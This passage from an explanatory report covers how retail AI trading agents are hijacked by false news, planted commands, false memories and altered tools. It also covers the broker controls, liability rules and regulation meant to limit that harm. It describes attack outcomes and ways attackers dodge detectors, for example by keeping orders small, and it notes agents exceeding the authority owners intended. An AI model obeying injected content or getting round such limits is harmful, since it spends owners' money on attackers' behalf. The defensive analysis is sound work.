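Raising the detection rate barely helps, because even a 100% rate would add only ten true alerts and leave all 9,999 false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 of the false alerts.

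A broker can flag fewer clean accounts by requiring two signals, such as unusual turnover and a purchase of a thinly traded stock. In the table, each signal on its own is assumed to catch 90% of compromised accounts and flag 1% of clean ones.

| When the broker raises an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal fires | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Either of two independent signals fires | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
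| Two independent signals both fire | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three independent signals all fire | 73 | 1 | 99% |
| Two related signals both fire | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Independence here means that, among clean accounts, one signal firing doesn't change the probability that the other will fire. The same must hold among compromised accounts. The broker can multiply the rates, so that 1% × 1% gives 0.01%, only if both conditions hold.

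In the last row, that assumption fails for clean accounts. An owner who switches to a riskier strategy may trade more and buy shares in smaller companies in the same week. If half of the clean accounts that trigger the first signal also trigger the second, about 5,000 false alerts remain.

The overlap between two signals matters much less among compromised accounts than among clean ones. If each signal catches 90 of 100 compromised accounts, between 80 and 90 accounts must trigger both. Among clean accounts, the overlap can be anywhere from zero to 9,999. A broker should therefore choose a second signal that honest owners seldom trigger at the same time as the first. If the first signal is an alert about turnover, adding a check for mismatches between the agent's and the broker's records would probably work better than adding a second measure of trading activity, at least for attacks that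 corrupt records.

The 90% can also change, because an attacker who knows that the broker requires both signals can avoid setting off one of them, perhaps by keeping orders small enough to leave turnover normal.

### Comparing defences fairly

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags every account catches every attack. Suppose detector A catches 95% of compromised accounts and flags 5% of clean ones, while detector B catches 80% and flags 0.5%. For the broker above, A would produce 95 true alerts and almost 50,000 false ones, and B would produce 80 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones.

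The difference may come only from where each developer set the alert threshold. Most detectors give each account a score and flag those above the threshold, so raising it reduces both true and false alerts. To compare the two, the broker could raise A's threshold until it also flags 0.5% of clean accounts. If A then catches only 60% of compromised accounts, B is the better detector at the level of false alarms the broker can handle.

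Wang and Saxena propose the same approach for defences against false news. Their test protocol measures how often attacks still succeed, how often the defence interferes with honest news, and how both rates change with the threshold. As reference points, they give an undefended agent, which has an attack success rate of 61.7% and no false positives, and a team in which one agent combines several analysts' views, which has an attack success rate of 9.5% and roughly no false positives.

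They then suggest that a content filter would improve on the team if it halved attack success with a false-positive rate of 5% or less. By their own numbers, such a filter would leave attack success at about 31%, which is worse than the team's rate, and could be no better on false positives.

The team's false-positive rate is also uncertain. The estimate is based on honest news about eight stocks. The team matched the single agent's decisions on all eight, which is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 31%.

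## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do with an account

Any detector will miss some attacks, and a false news story may contain nothing for it to detect. An owner can therefore assume that an outsider will sometimes steer the agent, and restrict the account so that a steered agent can do little damage. These restrictions work even if nobody recognises the attack. A $200 cap on each order blocks a $2,000 order whether the cause is a forged headline, a false entry in the agent's memory or a misplaced decimal point.

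### Why limits in the agent's instructions are weak

The easiest way to set a limit is to tell the agent about it, for example by writing that it must never put more than 10% of the account into one stock. The model reads that sentence along with the news and the tool results, and will probably obey it most of the time. But an attacker can keep trying. If the model breaks the rule in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 attempts is

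1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A broker's order system only compares the order with a numerical limit. It doesn't process news, so no wording in a news story can affect the result of this check.

Even when Claude Sonnet 3.7 had instructions to ask for confirmation before every transaction, more than a third of Patlan and colleagues' false-memory attacks succeeded. If the software had held every transaction until a person confirmed it, the model could not have skipped that step.

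An agent can also break a limit while trying to obey it. Yan and colleagues misled an agent about its holdings, and a 10% rule in its instructions would have done little to help, because the agent would have calculated the percentage from the false figures. A broker enforcing the same rule would use its own records. The instruction also doesn't help if a tool changes the order after the agent has decided, or if an intruder deletes the rule from the control panel.

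Limits enforced in code can fail too. Bankr's developers hard-coded a rule to ignore Grok, then lost it in a rewrite. Malware on the owner's computer might change a limit enforced there, while a broker's limit would stay in place unless the intruder could also log in and raise it. It would therefore make sense for a broker to require a fresh login, and perhaps a day's delay, before loosening a limit, but to let the owner tighten one immediately.

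### Robinhood's controls from May to November

When Robinhood launched agentic trading in May 2026, it restricted agents to trading stocks in separate accounts. It notified customers of every trade and let them disconnect the agent with one tap. The company also said agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but a preview is weaker than a required approval. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a support page for customers who connect outside agents, warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to.

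The agents that Robinhood announced in September for its own app came with an approval setting that is on by default. Customers can change it at any time, and PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) emphasizes this option because turning approvals off lets the agent act alone.

By November, agents could also buy options and crypto, according to Finder's *Robinhood Agentic Accounts*. Robinhood was still extending the approval setting to outside agents, and some customers using those agents did not have it yet.

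| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money the agent can trade with | Separate account only | Separate account only |
| What it can buy | Stocks | Stocks, options and crypto |
| Approval for outside agents | Previews "when appropriate" | Some customers have the setting |
| Approval for Robinhood's own agents | No such agents yet | On unless the customer switches it off |
| Sending crypto elsewhere | No crypto | Blocked |
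| Stopping the agent | One-tap disconnection | One-tap disconnection |

### Ring-fenced money

A ring-fenced account holds only the money the owner lets the agent use. If a customer has $50,000 at a broker and moves $2,000 into the agent's account, a hijacked agent can't use the other $48,000. The broker enforces this by rejecting the agent's orders in any other account. This is the simplest control in this section to understand and probably the hardest to bypass by manipulating the agent.

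But it doesn't protect the $2,000. Owners may also add money after a good month, even though a good month doesn't prove that the agent is sound.

If an agent can borrow, the owner can lose more than the deposit. Suppose an agent has $10,000 in its account, borrows another $10,000, and spends it all on a stock that falls 60%. The loss is $12,000, so the owner loses the whole deposit and owes $2,000. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* warns that an agentic account with margin (borrowing against the account) can lose more than the initial investment. That document was for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, and the terms for customers may differ. An owner who wants to limit the loss to the deposit should choose an account without margin.

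These limits restrict the agent's access to money but not to data. An outside agent connected to Robinhood can read the positions, balances, order history and account numbers for all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. An attacker who hijacked the agent might get it to reveal that information. The agent could also recommend a bad investment for the main account, and the owner might place the order themselves.

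### Trading without withdrawal rights

A broker can let an agent trade without letting it send money out of the account. A June version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools that an outside agent can use. They show accounts and prices, find stocks, and review, place or cancel orders, but none withdraws money. EconoTimes reported that Schwab's trial has a similar restriction. PrimeXBT, whose products include crypto futures, doesn't allow withdrawals or transfers through its AI connection. Leaving out a withdrawal tool is better than telling the agent not to use it, because a hijacked agent can't call a tool that doesn't exist.

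A thief with the owner's password can still log in and withdraw money directly. An attacker can also extract money through trades, as Kushnarev allegedly did by selling overpriced options to hacked accounts. This method is more relevant to Robinhood's agents now that they can trade options. Finder reports that the agents can't place orders that combine several options, but an attacker would only need an agent to buy one overpriced option.

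The owner may also have given the agent another way to pay. Robinhood's virtual credit card for agents has a spending limit that only the customer can change, and the customer can choose to approve each purchase. A limit of a few hundred dollars would block an expensive purchase, but not a $3 payment for the fake software licence that Zscaler found on a website aimed at AI agents.

Robinhood's agents can't transfer, stake or lend crypto, according to Finder. (Staking means locking up tokens to help run a blockchain in return for a reward.) The ban on transfers leaves them less exposed than an agent with its own wallet. A hijacked agent could still buy an overpriced token, but it couldn't send the customer's tokens to a stranger.

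In an ordinary crypto wallet, one secret key authorises both trades and transfers, so an owner cannot let an agent trade without also letting it transfer funds out. The Bankr wallet linked to Grok had permission levels, but these gave little protection once a membership token had widened its powers to transfer funds. A wallet that runs as a smart contract can protect funds better by checking each payment against rules stored on the blockchain, such as a daily maximum. The agent then needs only a secondary key that works within those rules, while the owner keeps the main key elsewhere. This protection works only if the contract code is correct and the agent never has access to the main key.

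### Credentials that the model never sees

An agent doesn't need its owner's password to trade. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes a system in which the customer logs in on the broker's own page and the AI platform never receives the login details. Connections like this usually give the agent's software an access token, a string of characters that stands for a limited set of permissions. The software can attach the token to requests without showing it to the model, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it.

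An agent's access token should permit only what its job requires. IG Australia made its ChatGPT connection read-only (Finance Magnates, *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*), so even a fully hijacked assistant could not place an order through it. Interactive Brokers customers who connected Claude could permit, prohibit or always allow access to balances, orders and positions (Praissman, 2026, *Talk to Your Portfolio*). But they set these permissions in Claude's own app, so someone who took over a customer's Claude account could presumably loosen them.

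A short expiry time limits the damage from a stolen token. If a token expires when the market closes at 4 p.m., a thief who copies it at 3 p.m. has an hour to use it. A short expiry time does much less against an attacker who is steering the agent, because the agent's software will get a new token the next morning as usual.

Another option is to have the exchange accept the agent's commands only from an approved server address, so a stolen key would not work from another computer. MEXC's *SlowMist warns AI trading agents can be hacked to drain funds* (2026), a repost of a crypto news article, describes this advice from the exchange Bitget, which also recommends giving the agent a separate sub-account with no withdrawal permission.

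Malware on the approved server would still work. According to the same article, SlowMist, a blockchain security company, found malware in nearly 10% of the plug-ins on ClawHub, a marketplace for AI agent add-ons. The malware collected browser cookies and server login keys. Even a credential hidden from the model can therefore be easy to steal if it is on the same machine as the agent's add-ons. A separate service that holds the credential and sends the orders would be safer.

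### Approved assets and payees

A list of approved stocks can take away most of an attacker's profit. The attacker needs the agent to buy an obscure stock, and the broker can refuse that order if the stock isn't on the owner's list. A false story about Apple may still make the agent buy Apple, and the owner may lose money on that trade, though probably far less than on an inflated stock that nobody else wants.

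Some owners use an agent because it can find stocks they have never heard of. The first sample request on Robinhood's support page is for a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". An agent limited to an approved list of stocks could not fulfill that request.

A rule based on trading volume is more flexible. A broker might limit each order to 0.1% of the shares that normally change hands in a day, which would allow 50,000 shares of a stock that trades 50 million but only 20 shares of one that trades 20,000. Yet if 500 agents each bought 20 shares of the smaller stock, they would buy 10,000 in total, half of a normal day's volume. Only the broker can prevent this, by adding up the orders of all its agents and capping the total. Such a cap would also limit legitimate trading on the day of a real takeover bid.

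An agent restricted to buying assets on a list must not be able to edit that list. Robinhood's in-app agents can build watchlists, so an owner who told an agent to buy only from a watchlist would be trusting it not to add to the watchlist.

For payments, the equivalent is a list of recipients the owner has approved in advance. A wallet restricted to such a list would have blocked the transfer of Grok's tokens to the attacker. This doesn't suit a bot like Lobstar Wilde, which tipped strangers, so its owner would have to rely on a small cap on each payment and on the day's total.

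### Limits on each order

A pre-trade limit is a rule, enforced outside the model, that blocks an order before it reaches the market. US brokers already run some of these checks under the market access rule. In September, Roberts reported that Robinhood's customers could limit how much their agents traded at a time. Robinhood describes the agent as trading "within the strategy and limits you set". Neither description makes clear whether Robinhood's order system rejects an order over the limit or the agent only receives the limit as an instruction, which a hijacked agent could ignore.

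Warnings don't limit what an agent can do either. One of the tools on Robinhood's June list simulates an order and returns warnings before the trade, but the warnings go to the agent, which places the order with a separate tool. A steered agent might ignore the warnings or never request them.

In a community project listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the agent must request a preview of each order, and ordinary code then compares the order with the owner's risk limits. If the order passes, the code issues a single-use confirmation token, and no order can go through without one. The code checks the limits again when the agent uses the token, in case the price or the holdings have changed. Trading is off until the owner enables it.

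The token proves that the order passed the rules, but it doesn't prove that a person approved it, because the model itself receives the token. The rules also need limits that suit the account. A limit of $5,000 per order doesn't protect a $2,000 account, because a single order could use the whole balance.

An agent needs a limit on how often it can trade as well as on the size of each order. According to the employee agreement, Robinhood's test version could run automated tasks as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a normal trading day. At one order a minute, an agent limited to $200 per order could empty a $2,000 account in ten minutes.

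### Why five small losses can undo a limit

Suppose an account holds $10,000 and a false story persuades the agent to spend all of it on a stock at twice its real value. When the price falls back, the stock is worth $5,000 and the owner has lost $5,000. In general,

loss = amount spent × (1 − real value / price paid)

Suppose a false story leads an agent to spend an entire $10,000 account on one stock, which then falls by half. The account loses $5,000. If the broker allows no more than 10% of the account in any one stock, the agent can spend only $1,000 and loses $500, even if nobody detects the false story.

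But the attacker can invent stories about other stocks too. Five purchases of $1,000 each would all obey the rule and lose $2,500 in total, half of what the agent would have lost with no limit.

It can get worse if the agent sells each stock after the fall and uses the cash again. Each round then costs 5% of whatever remains in the account. After 14 rounds the account has lost

$10,000 × (1 − 0.95^14) ≈ $5,123

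This is more than it would have lost in one purchase with no limit. Retail agents do trade the same money repeatedly. Finder reports more than $1.6 billion of trading in Robinhood's agentic accounts, about six times the $250 million they held in October.

A cumulative limit counts all purchases in a period. If the agent can spend no more than 15% of the account on new purchases in a week, five false stories can cost at most $750 that week, however many stocks they involve. The limit should count total purchases rather than purchases minus sales, or the agent could keep selling and buying again.

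A rule that suspends the agent once it has lost, say, 5% of the account is more useful against a slow attack that lasts for weeks than against an inflated price. While the price is still high, the account appears to have lost nothing, so the agent could make all five purchases before the first loss showed up.

### Smaller limits for unverified news

If the same limit applies to every purchase, an agent can spend as much based on an anonymous post as on a company's official filing. The broker or the agent's software could instead let the agent put up to 10% of the account into a stock when a reliable source confirms the reason for the trade, and up to 2% otherwise. Either could also cap unverified purchases at a combined 5% of the account per week.

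| Limits on the $10,000 account | Stocks bought | Total spent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 10% per stock | 1 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 10% per stock | 5 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 10% per stock, 15% per week | 5 | $1,500 | $750 |
| 2% per stock, 5% per week (unverified) | 5 | $500 | $250 |

The table covers a case in which every stock costs twice its real value and all the purchases happen in the same week. In the last two rows, the weekly limit keeps some of the five purchases below the limit per stock.

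Tighter limits also reduce the profit from true reports. Suppose a true report earns 5% on the money invested. A $1,000 purchase makes $50 and a $200 purchase makes $10, so the smaller limit gives up $40. When the report is false, the smaller limit saves $400, because the loss falls from $500 to $100. If q is the share of unverified reports that are false, the tighter limit pays for itself when

400q > 40(1 − q), or q > 9.1%

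An agent that reads a good news service might never see that many false reports. On social media, 9% doesn't seem hard to reach, especially if an attacker has chosen the stock.

If the model decides whether a report is verified, a forged article that cites three invented sources may qualify for the larger limit. Separate software would have to make the check, for instance by looking for a matching filing on the SEC's website. Most rumours won't appear in official filings, so many true reports would stay under the smaller limit.

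These limits would matter for the agent that Wang and Saxena tested, which typically placed about $16,000 of orders after a false report that encouraged buying. If the stock had cost twice its real value, the agent would have lost about $8,000. A broker that limited the orders to 10% of the agent's own $10,000 would have reduced the loss to $500.

### Human approval

Requiring the owner to approve each order blocks any trade they recognise as wrong. This works best when the error is visible in the order itself, such as a purchase of 2,000 shares instead of 20. The approval screen has to come from the broker and show the order the broker received. If the agent writes the summary instead, a corrupted agent or tool could show the owner one order and send the broker another.

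Trades based on false news are harder for an owner to catch when reviewing orders. The owner sees an order to buy 20 shares of a familiar carmaker, with a plausible reason, and may have read the same false story that morning. Checking the reason properly could take longer than making the trade without an agent.

Approving requests also becomes a habit. If an agent asks for approval ten times each trading day and the owner spends 30 seconds on each request, the owner spends about 21 hours a year on about 2,500 requests. If one of them results from an attack, the owner has to spot it after months in which approving was always the right answer.

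The benefit of requiring the owner's approval depends on what share of bad requests the owner approves. If a bad trade would lose $500 and the owner approves 80% of such trades, the average loss falls only to $400. If the owner approves 20%, it falls to $100.

Related research suggests that warnings alone don't make people reject steered recommendations. In the book-choice experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels only slightly reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book. But those participants weren't approving trades with their own savings, so the result doesn't show how many bad orders an owner would approve.

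Asking the owner for approval less often may help. The broker could let routine orders through and ask only when the agent wants to buy a stock for the first time, trade something thinly traded, or spend more than a set amount. If this produced one request a week, the owner would have more reason to read it. An attacker might then keep each order just below the set amount, which is another reason to have a cumulative limit.

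Waiting for approval conflicts with what many people want from an agent. Loops, Robinhood's planned feature for standing instructions, could run a strategy while the customer sleeps, but with approvals on, the agent would have to wait until the customer woke up. Customers who want overnight trading therefore have a strong incentive to switch approvals off, which would let the agent trade without approval when they are least able to notice a problem.

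Making an agent wait for its owner's approval before it trades can help even if the owner checks nothing. The market gain from the false tariff report of April 2025 lasted about half an hour, so an owner who took an hour to answer a request would probably have seen the denial first. Because prices can change during the wait, an approval should expire after a set time and include the highest price the owner will pay.

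Interactive Brokers originally relied on approval much more than Robinhood did. Its AI connection worked with the customer's existing account, so the company used the approval step to limit what a hijacked agent could do, whereas Robinhood used a separate account.

Robinhood added approvals in September, while Interactive Brokers began letting eligible clients replace approvals with their own criteria in October. If the agent can use the whole existing account, those criteria have to provide the protection that approval used to give. They would do so only if the broker's system enforced them, because an agent that interpreted them itself could misapply them after reading false news.

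### Disconnecting the agent

The last control is to cut off the agent's access to the account. Robinhood customers can do this with one tap. Interactive Brokers clients can do it through the broker's website at any time, according to the company's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*. Both brokers enforce the cutoff themselves, so it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

Disconnecting a hijacked agent stops new orders but doesn't undo earlier ones. Under the employee agreement for Robinhood's test version, disabling the agent doesn't cancel or reverse an order that Robinhood has already received. The owner should therefore check for open orders straight away and cancel any suspicious ones. The account will also still hold whatever the agent bought, and selling it all at once could make the loss worse if the stock is thinly traded.

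The owner also has to notice the problem in time. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade, but an owner can easily miss these at night or ignore them when there are many. Even an attentive owner might have only minutes to react, as in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. Robinhood's product page warns that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A broker could suspend an agent automatically when an alert fires and let the owner restart it, though every false alarm would then interrupt an agent that hasn't been hijacked.

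A false memory remains after the agent is disconnected, so the owner needs to clear or restore the agent's records before reconnecting it. Switching off the agent doesn't protect a crypto wallet if the attacker has copied the main key. The owner has to move the remaining funds to a new wallet before the attacker takes them.

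## Who is responsible for losses and what regulators require

Suppose a customer puts $2,000 into an account for an outside AI agent, connects the agent to the broker and turns off approvals. Someone publishes a false story about a small battery company, and the agent spends $1,800 on 1,000 of its shares. The next day the company denies the story and the shares fall from $1.80 to $0.90. The customer has lost $900 and wants it back.

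The broker received the order through a connection the customer had authorised and filled it correctly. The AI developer sold a general-purpose model and didn't choose the stock. The attacker, who sold battery shares to the agent at the peak price, is anonymous. Lawyers interviewed for Jaupi's *AI Agents Can Move Money* (2026) expect the first lawsuits, rather than new laws, to settle most disputes of this kind.

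### What the customer agreed to

Robinhood tells customers in its May disclosures, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

 

Robinhood tells customers on a support page that "all investment decisions are yours". Its *EU Crypto User Agreement* goes further, letting the company treat any order placed through the account as authorised by the customer. Under its *Crypto Customer Agreement* for the US, customers agree that giving a third party access is "solely at my risk".

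A US broker can't use a contract to escape its regulatory duties. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or the rules of bodies such as FINRA. Robinhood's terms can make the customer bear an ordinary trading loss, but they don't determine whether Robinhood met those duties.

Customers usually have to take such disputes to arbitration. *When AI Picks the Trades*, a law firm's blog post, predicts that regulators and arbitrators are unlikely to accept that only the client is responsible.

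*Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), by lawyers at the US firm Husch Blackwell, says Robinhood's wording suggests that the customer is also responsible for any civil or criminal violations by the agent. This seems to read too much into the wording, because a contract that assigns losses can't also determine who is guilty of a crime.

Robinhood also promised in May that if a trade looked wrong, its support team could review the customer's instructions and the agent's actions and help resolve the dispute. That could help a customer whose agent bought 2,000 shares instead of 20. But in the battery case, the team would see an agent trading on the news, as its owner had asked.

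### Whether the trade was authorised

A broker that trades without a customer's authority generally has to remedy the customer's loss. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, covers transfers out of an account, such as sales. If the order didn't come from the customer or someone authorized to act for them, the broker must restore the securities or pay damages. A customer who learns of the trade and accepts it can lose that protection, so it's important to object quickly.

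Trades by an AI agent that an attacker has steered are harder to classify than trades by a thief with a stolen password, because the customer authorised the agent but not the thief. US agency law generally treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, and a federal law on electronic signatures recognises contracts formed by "electronic agents". Chanté Eliaszadeh, a lawyer quoted by Jaupi, concludes that users are usually responsible at first for what their agents decide.

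The customer's case depends on how the attacker caused the trade:

| Cause of the trade | Customer's best argument | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| False news | The agent relied on a lie | Weak, because the agent followed its owner's instructions |
| Planted command | An outsider gave the instruction | Uncertain |
| A tool that altered the order | The agent never decided to place this order | Better, unless the customer chose the tool |
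| Stolen login details | The customer gave no order at all | Strongest |

The strengths are estimates because there is little case law on AI agents. If a human assistant buys shares after reading a hoax, the trade is still authorised, so a customer has little basis for disputing a trade that an AI agent made because of false news.

FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* explains that prompt injection needs no break-in, because the attack misuses access the system already has. In a case about a planted command, a broker could cite this to stress that the access was legitimate, and a customer could cite it to stress that an outsider misused that access.

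The same uncertainty affects payments. Regulation E protects US consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but usually not when a scammer persuades them to send the money themselves. Eliaszadeh writes that if an agent obeys a planted payment command, a court could treat the attack like stolen credentials and call the payment unauthorised, or decide that the customer authorised it by giving the agent access. According to Eliaszadeh, no regulator or court had resolved the question by August 2026.

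Even a ruling for consumers wouldn't help the battery customer, because Regulation E exempts transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker.

### Investor compensation

Robinhood's brokerage companies belong to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers when a member broker fails and their cash or securities are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash. Customers might mistake this protection for insurance against fraud.

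In the battery case, the broker is solvent and the account still holds all 1,000 shares. Their price has fallen, and SIPC doesn't compensate customers for that.

### The AI developer's position

The developer can argue that it sold a general tool and that the customer chose the account, strategy and settings. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* supports this with the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. It gives the example of a registered securities firm that uses a generic model, and says the firm is better placed than the developer to prevent violations.

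That example fits a retail customer less well. The owner can easily keep approvals on but can't train a model to ignore planted commands. The developer can do that for all its users at once. The broker is probably best placed to block a large purchase of a thinly traded stock. Which party can most easily prevent the loss therefore depends on the attack.

A developer could still face a negligence claim if it released an agent without reasonable safeguards or ignored known security risks. Eliaszadeh would also hold the "deployer" liable when a corrupted data feed makes an agent malfunction. Retail customers who connect an agent to their own account may be its deployers, and so could be liable under this approach.

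Felix Shipkevich, another lawyer Jaupi interviewed, thinks model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic face less risk because they generally require people to approve important financial decisions. That defence is weaker when a broker lets customers switch approvals off.

A developer would have more duties if the law treated it as a broker or an investment adviser. Under the tests described in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, a broker is in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others, and an adviser is in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. A company that sells a stock-picking agent comes closer to both definitions than one that sells a general chatbot. A registered adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty. According to LexBlog, the SEC will probably decide who counts as an adviser case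 by case, which could take years of litigation.

### The attacker and the question of intent

US law is clearest about the attacker's liability. The main securities fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, a high degree of recklessness. Someone who invents a story to sell battery shares at a higher price has that intent, whether people or software read the story.

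LexBlog's lawyers warn that intent becomes hard to establish when an AI agent makes the decision. For example, US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution, and an agent might place and cancel orders this way without anyone telling it to. This difficulty is real when an agent manipulates markets by itself, but it matters much less when a person has steered the agent, because investigators can look at that person's intent. The battery customer, who knew nothing about the story, didn't intend to deceive anyone.

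The customer probably couldn't recover the $900 by suing the attacker. They would first have to identify the attacker, who may be abroad and trading under false names, as the SEC alleges Kushnarev did. A private fraud claim normally requires the victim to have relied on the lie. The customer never read the story, so a court would have to decide whether the agent's reliance counts. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance when it brings its own case.

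### Duties that US brokers already have

US brokers have several duties relevant to AI trading agents, but most depend on what the broker or its staff do. The table compares an agent that the broker supplies with one that the customer brings.

| Duty | Broker's own agent | Customer's outside agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision (FINRA Rule 3110) | Covered | Covers the broker's connection, not the agent's reasoning |
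| Pre-trade controls (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Covers its orders | Covers its orders |
| Identity-theft programme (SEC Regulation S-ID) | Covers stolen identities | Covers stolen identities |
| Communications (FINRA Rule 2210) | Covers its messages to customers | Covers the broker's advertising, not the agent's messages |
| Recommendations (SEC Regulation Best Interest) | Covered if it recommends a trade | Not covered unless the broker recommends something |

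Rule 3110 requires a broker to maintain a reasonable system for supervising its business and the people who work for it. A customer's copy of Claude doesn't work for the broker, but the broker still has to supervise the service it offers, including how it connects agents and handles alerts.

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, reaches an outside agent most directly because it applies to orders regardless of who or what decided on them. The SEC adopted it in 2010. A firm with access to an exchange must automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors because of their price or size. The firm must also keep direct control of these checks, so a limit that exists only in the customer's agent would not satisfy the rule. (A retail broker that sends its orders to another firm may leave the formal duty with that firm.)

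The rule would not have stopped the battery trade. An $1,800 order in a $2,000 account is within the customer's means and doesn't look like a typing error. If 500 agents placed the same order, each order could still pass, even though together they would buy $900,000 of stock. The rule mainly protects brokers and markets from orders that nobody can pay for or meant to send, and it doesn't require a broker to ask whether a purchase is wise.

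Regulation S-ID requires brokers to maintain a written programme for detecting and responding to identity theft. The rule covers a thief who logs in with a customer's password, but not someone who publishes a false story.

FINRA Rule 2210 requires a broker's communications to be fair and balanced, and it bans misleading claims. A broker that advertised an agent as safe from manipulation could break this rule. According to its list of notices, FINRA sought comments until 11 September 2026 on changes to modernise the rule.

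Anti-money-laundering law also requires brokers to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including related ones that add up to that amount. The single battery order is too small to require a report, but a broker that noticed 500 coordinated purchases might have to report them. A report helps investigators but doesn't compensate the customer.

### FINRA's statements on agents

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its December 2025 oversight report, describes the regulator's rules as technologically neutral, meaning they apply to a broker's use of AI as they would to any other tool. FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or misuse sensitive data. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, record its actions, restrict its behaviour and decide when a person should intervene.

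These were suggestions for firms that develop or use agents themselves. In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, described six types of agent that brokers were exploring in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, including one that analyses markets, devises strategies and executes trades. He noted that the post created no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones.

FINRA's suggested practices became more specific on 7 December 2026. Almazora reports that they now include keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, and giving someone clear authority to shut the agents down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms reported using generative AI, double the share a year earlier.

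FINRA's suggestion fits poorly with what brokers now sell. Retail trading agents are built to access a trading system, so a firm could follow the suggestion for its internal agents while inviting customers to connect agents that do the opposite.

### The unanswered letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood's launch, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about agentic trading. The Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) published the letter, which asked for written answers by 31 July. Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) names eight members behind it. (The published copy has only seven signature blocks, without one for Brittany Pettersen.)

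Question 6, which is central to the battery dispute, is whether a customer's decision to use a third-party agent alters, limits or removes any of the broker's obligations. Question 12 is whether the SEC has assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information, prompt injection or social media rumours. Other questions cover order-size limits, transaction logs, dispute processes, when a developer must register, and whether many similar agents might trade together. The last is whether Congress needs to change the law.

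The SEC does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no response by 13 August, and none seems to have surfaced by early December. The SEC may have answered the members privately. It had no obligation to answer, because the letter was a request from members of the minority party, not a subpoena.

In May, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. On 23 October, the SEC (2026) announced that its examiners would look at emerging technologies, including "super intelligence", in the coming year. The announcement did not mention agentic trading.

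### The European Union and Japan

The EU regulates algorithmic trading under a 2014 law known as MiFID II. Its definition covers a computer that decides, with little or no human involvement, whether to place an order, when, at what price or in what quantity, which fits AI trading agents well. Investment firms that trade this way must notify their regulators, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. Detailed standards also require them to have a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

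The duties on algorithmic trading fall on investment firms, and a person trading their own savings generally isn't one. The definition of algorithmic trading also excludes systems that only route orders, so a broker that passes on orders from a customer's agent may not be trading algorithmically itself. The rules would be much more likely to apply if the broker supplied the agent and let it choose trades for customers.

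The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, has a similar boundary. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and control their contracts with technology suppliers. The Act covers a broker's MCP server and a model the broker buys for its own agent. If the customer chooses and pays for the model, its provider isn't the broker's supplier.

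EU law is stricter than US law about false news. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, spreading false information that gives misleading signals about a stock can be manipulation if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. A regulator therefore doesn't always have to prove intent to deceive. This makes it easier to bring a case against the attacker but doesn't give the customer a claim against the broker.

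Since 2018 Japan has required high-speed traders to register, but the rule targets firms that use special arrangements to send orders faster, which a retail agent doesn't need. During a wave of account hijackings in 2025, ten large brokers agreed through their industry association to compensate victims to some extent, whatever their contracts said. Those victims had lost control of their logins, however, and Japanese brokers have made no such promise to customers whose own agents trade on false information.

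### Whether existing rules are enough

One argument for technology-neutral rules is that they already apply, while a new rule might take years to write and describe models no longer in use. Atkins gives the example of electronic trading systems in the 1990s. The SEC first let them develop under individual letters of permission, then wrote a framework once it understood the market. Debevoise says brokers and advisers can't escape their duties with a "GenAI made me do it" defence.

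The duties above apply to US brokers whether or not an order comes from an AI, so it is not literally true that AI trading has no rules. Some people in the industry still see hardly any. Nauman Anees, chief executive of ThinkMarkets, a broker whose plug-in lets outside models operate a trader's account, told Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* that "there is no AI governance or rules" and that any would be hard to enforce.

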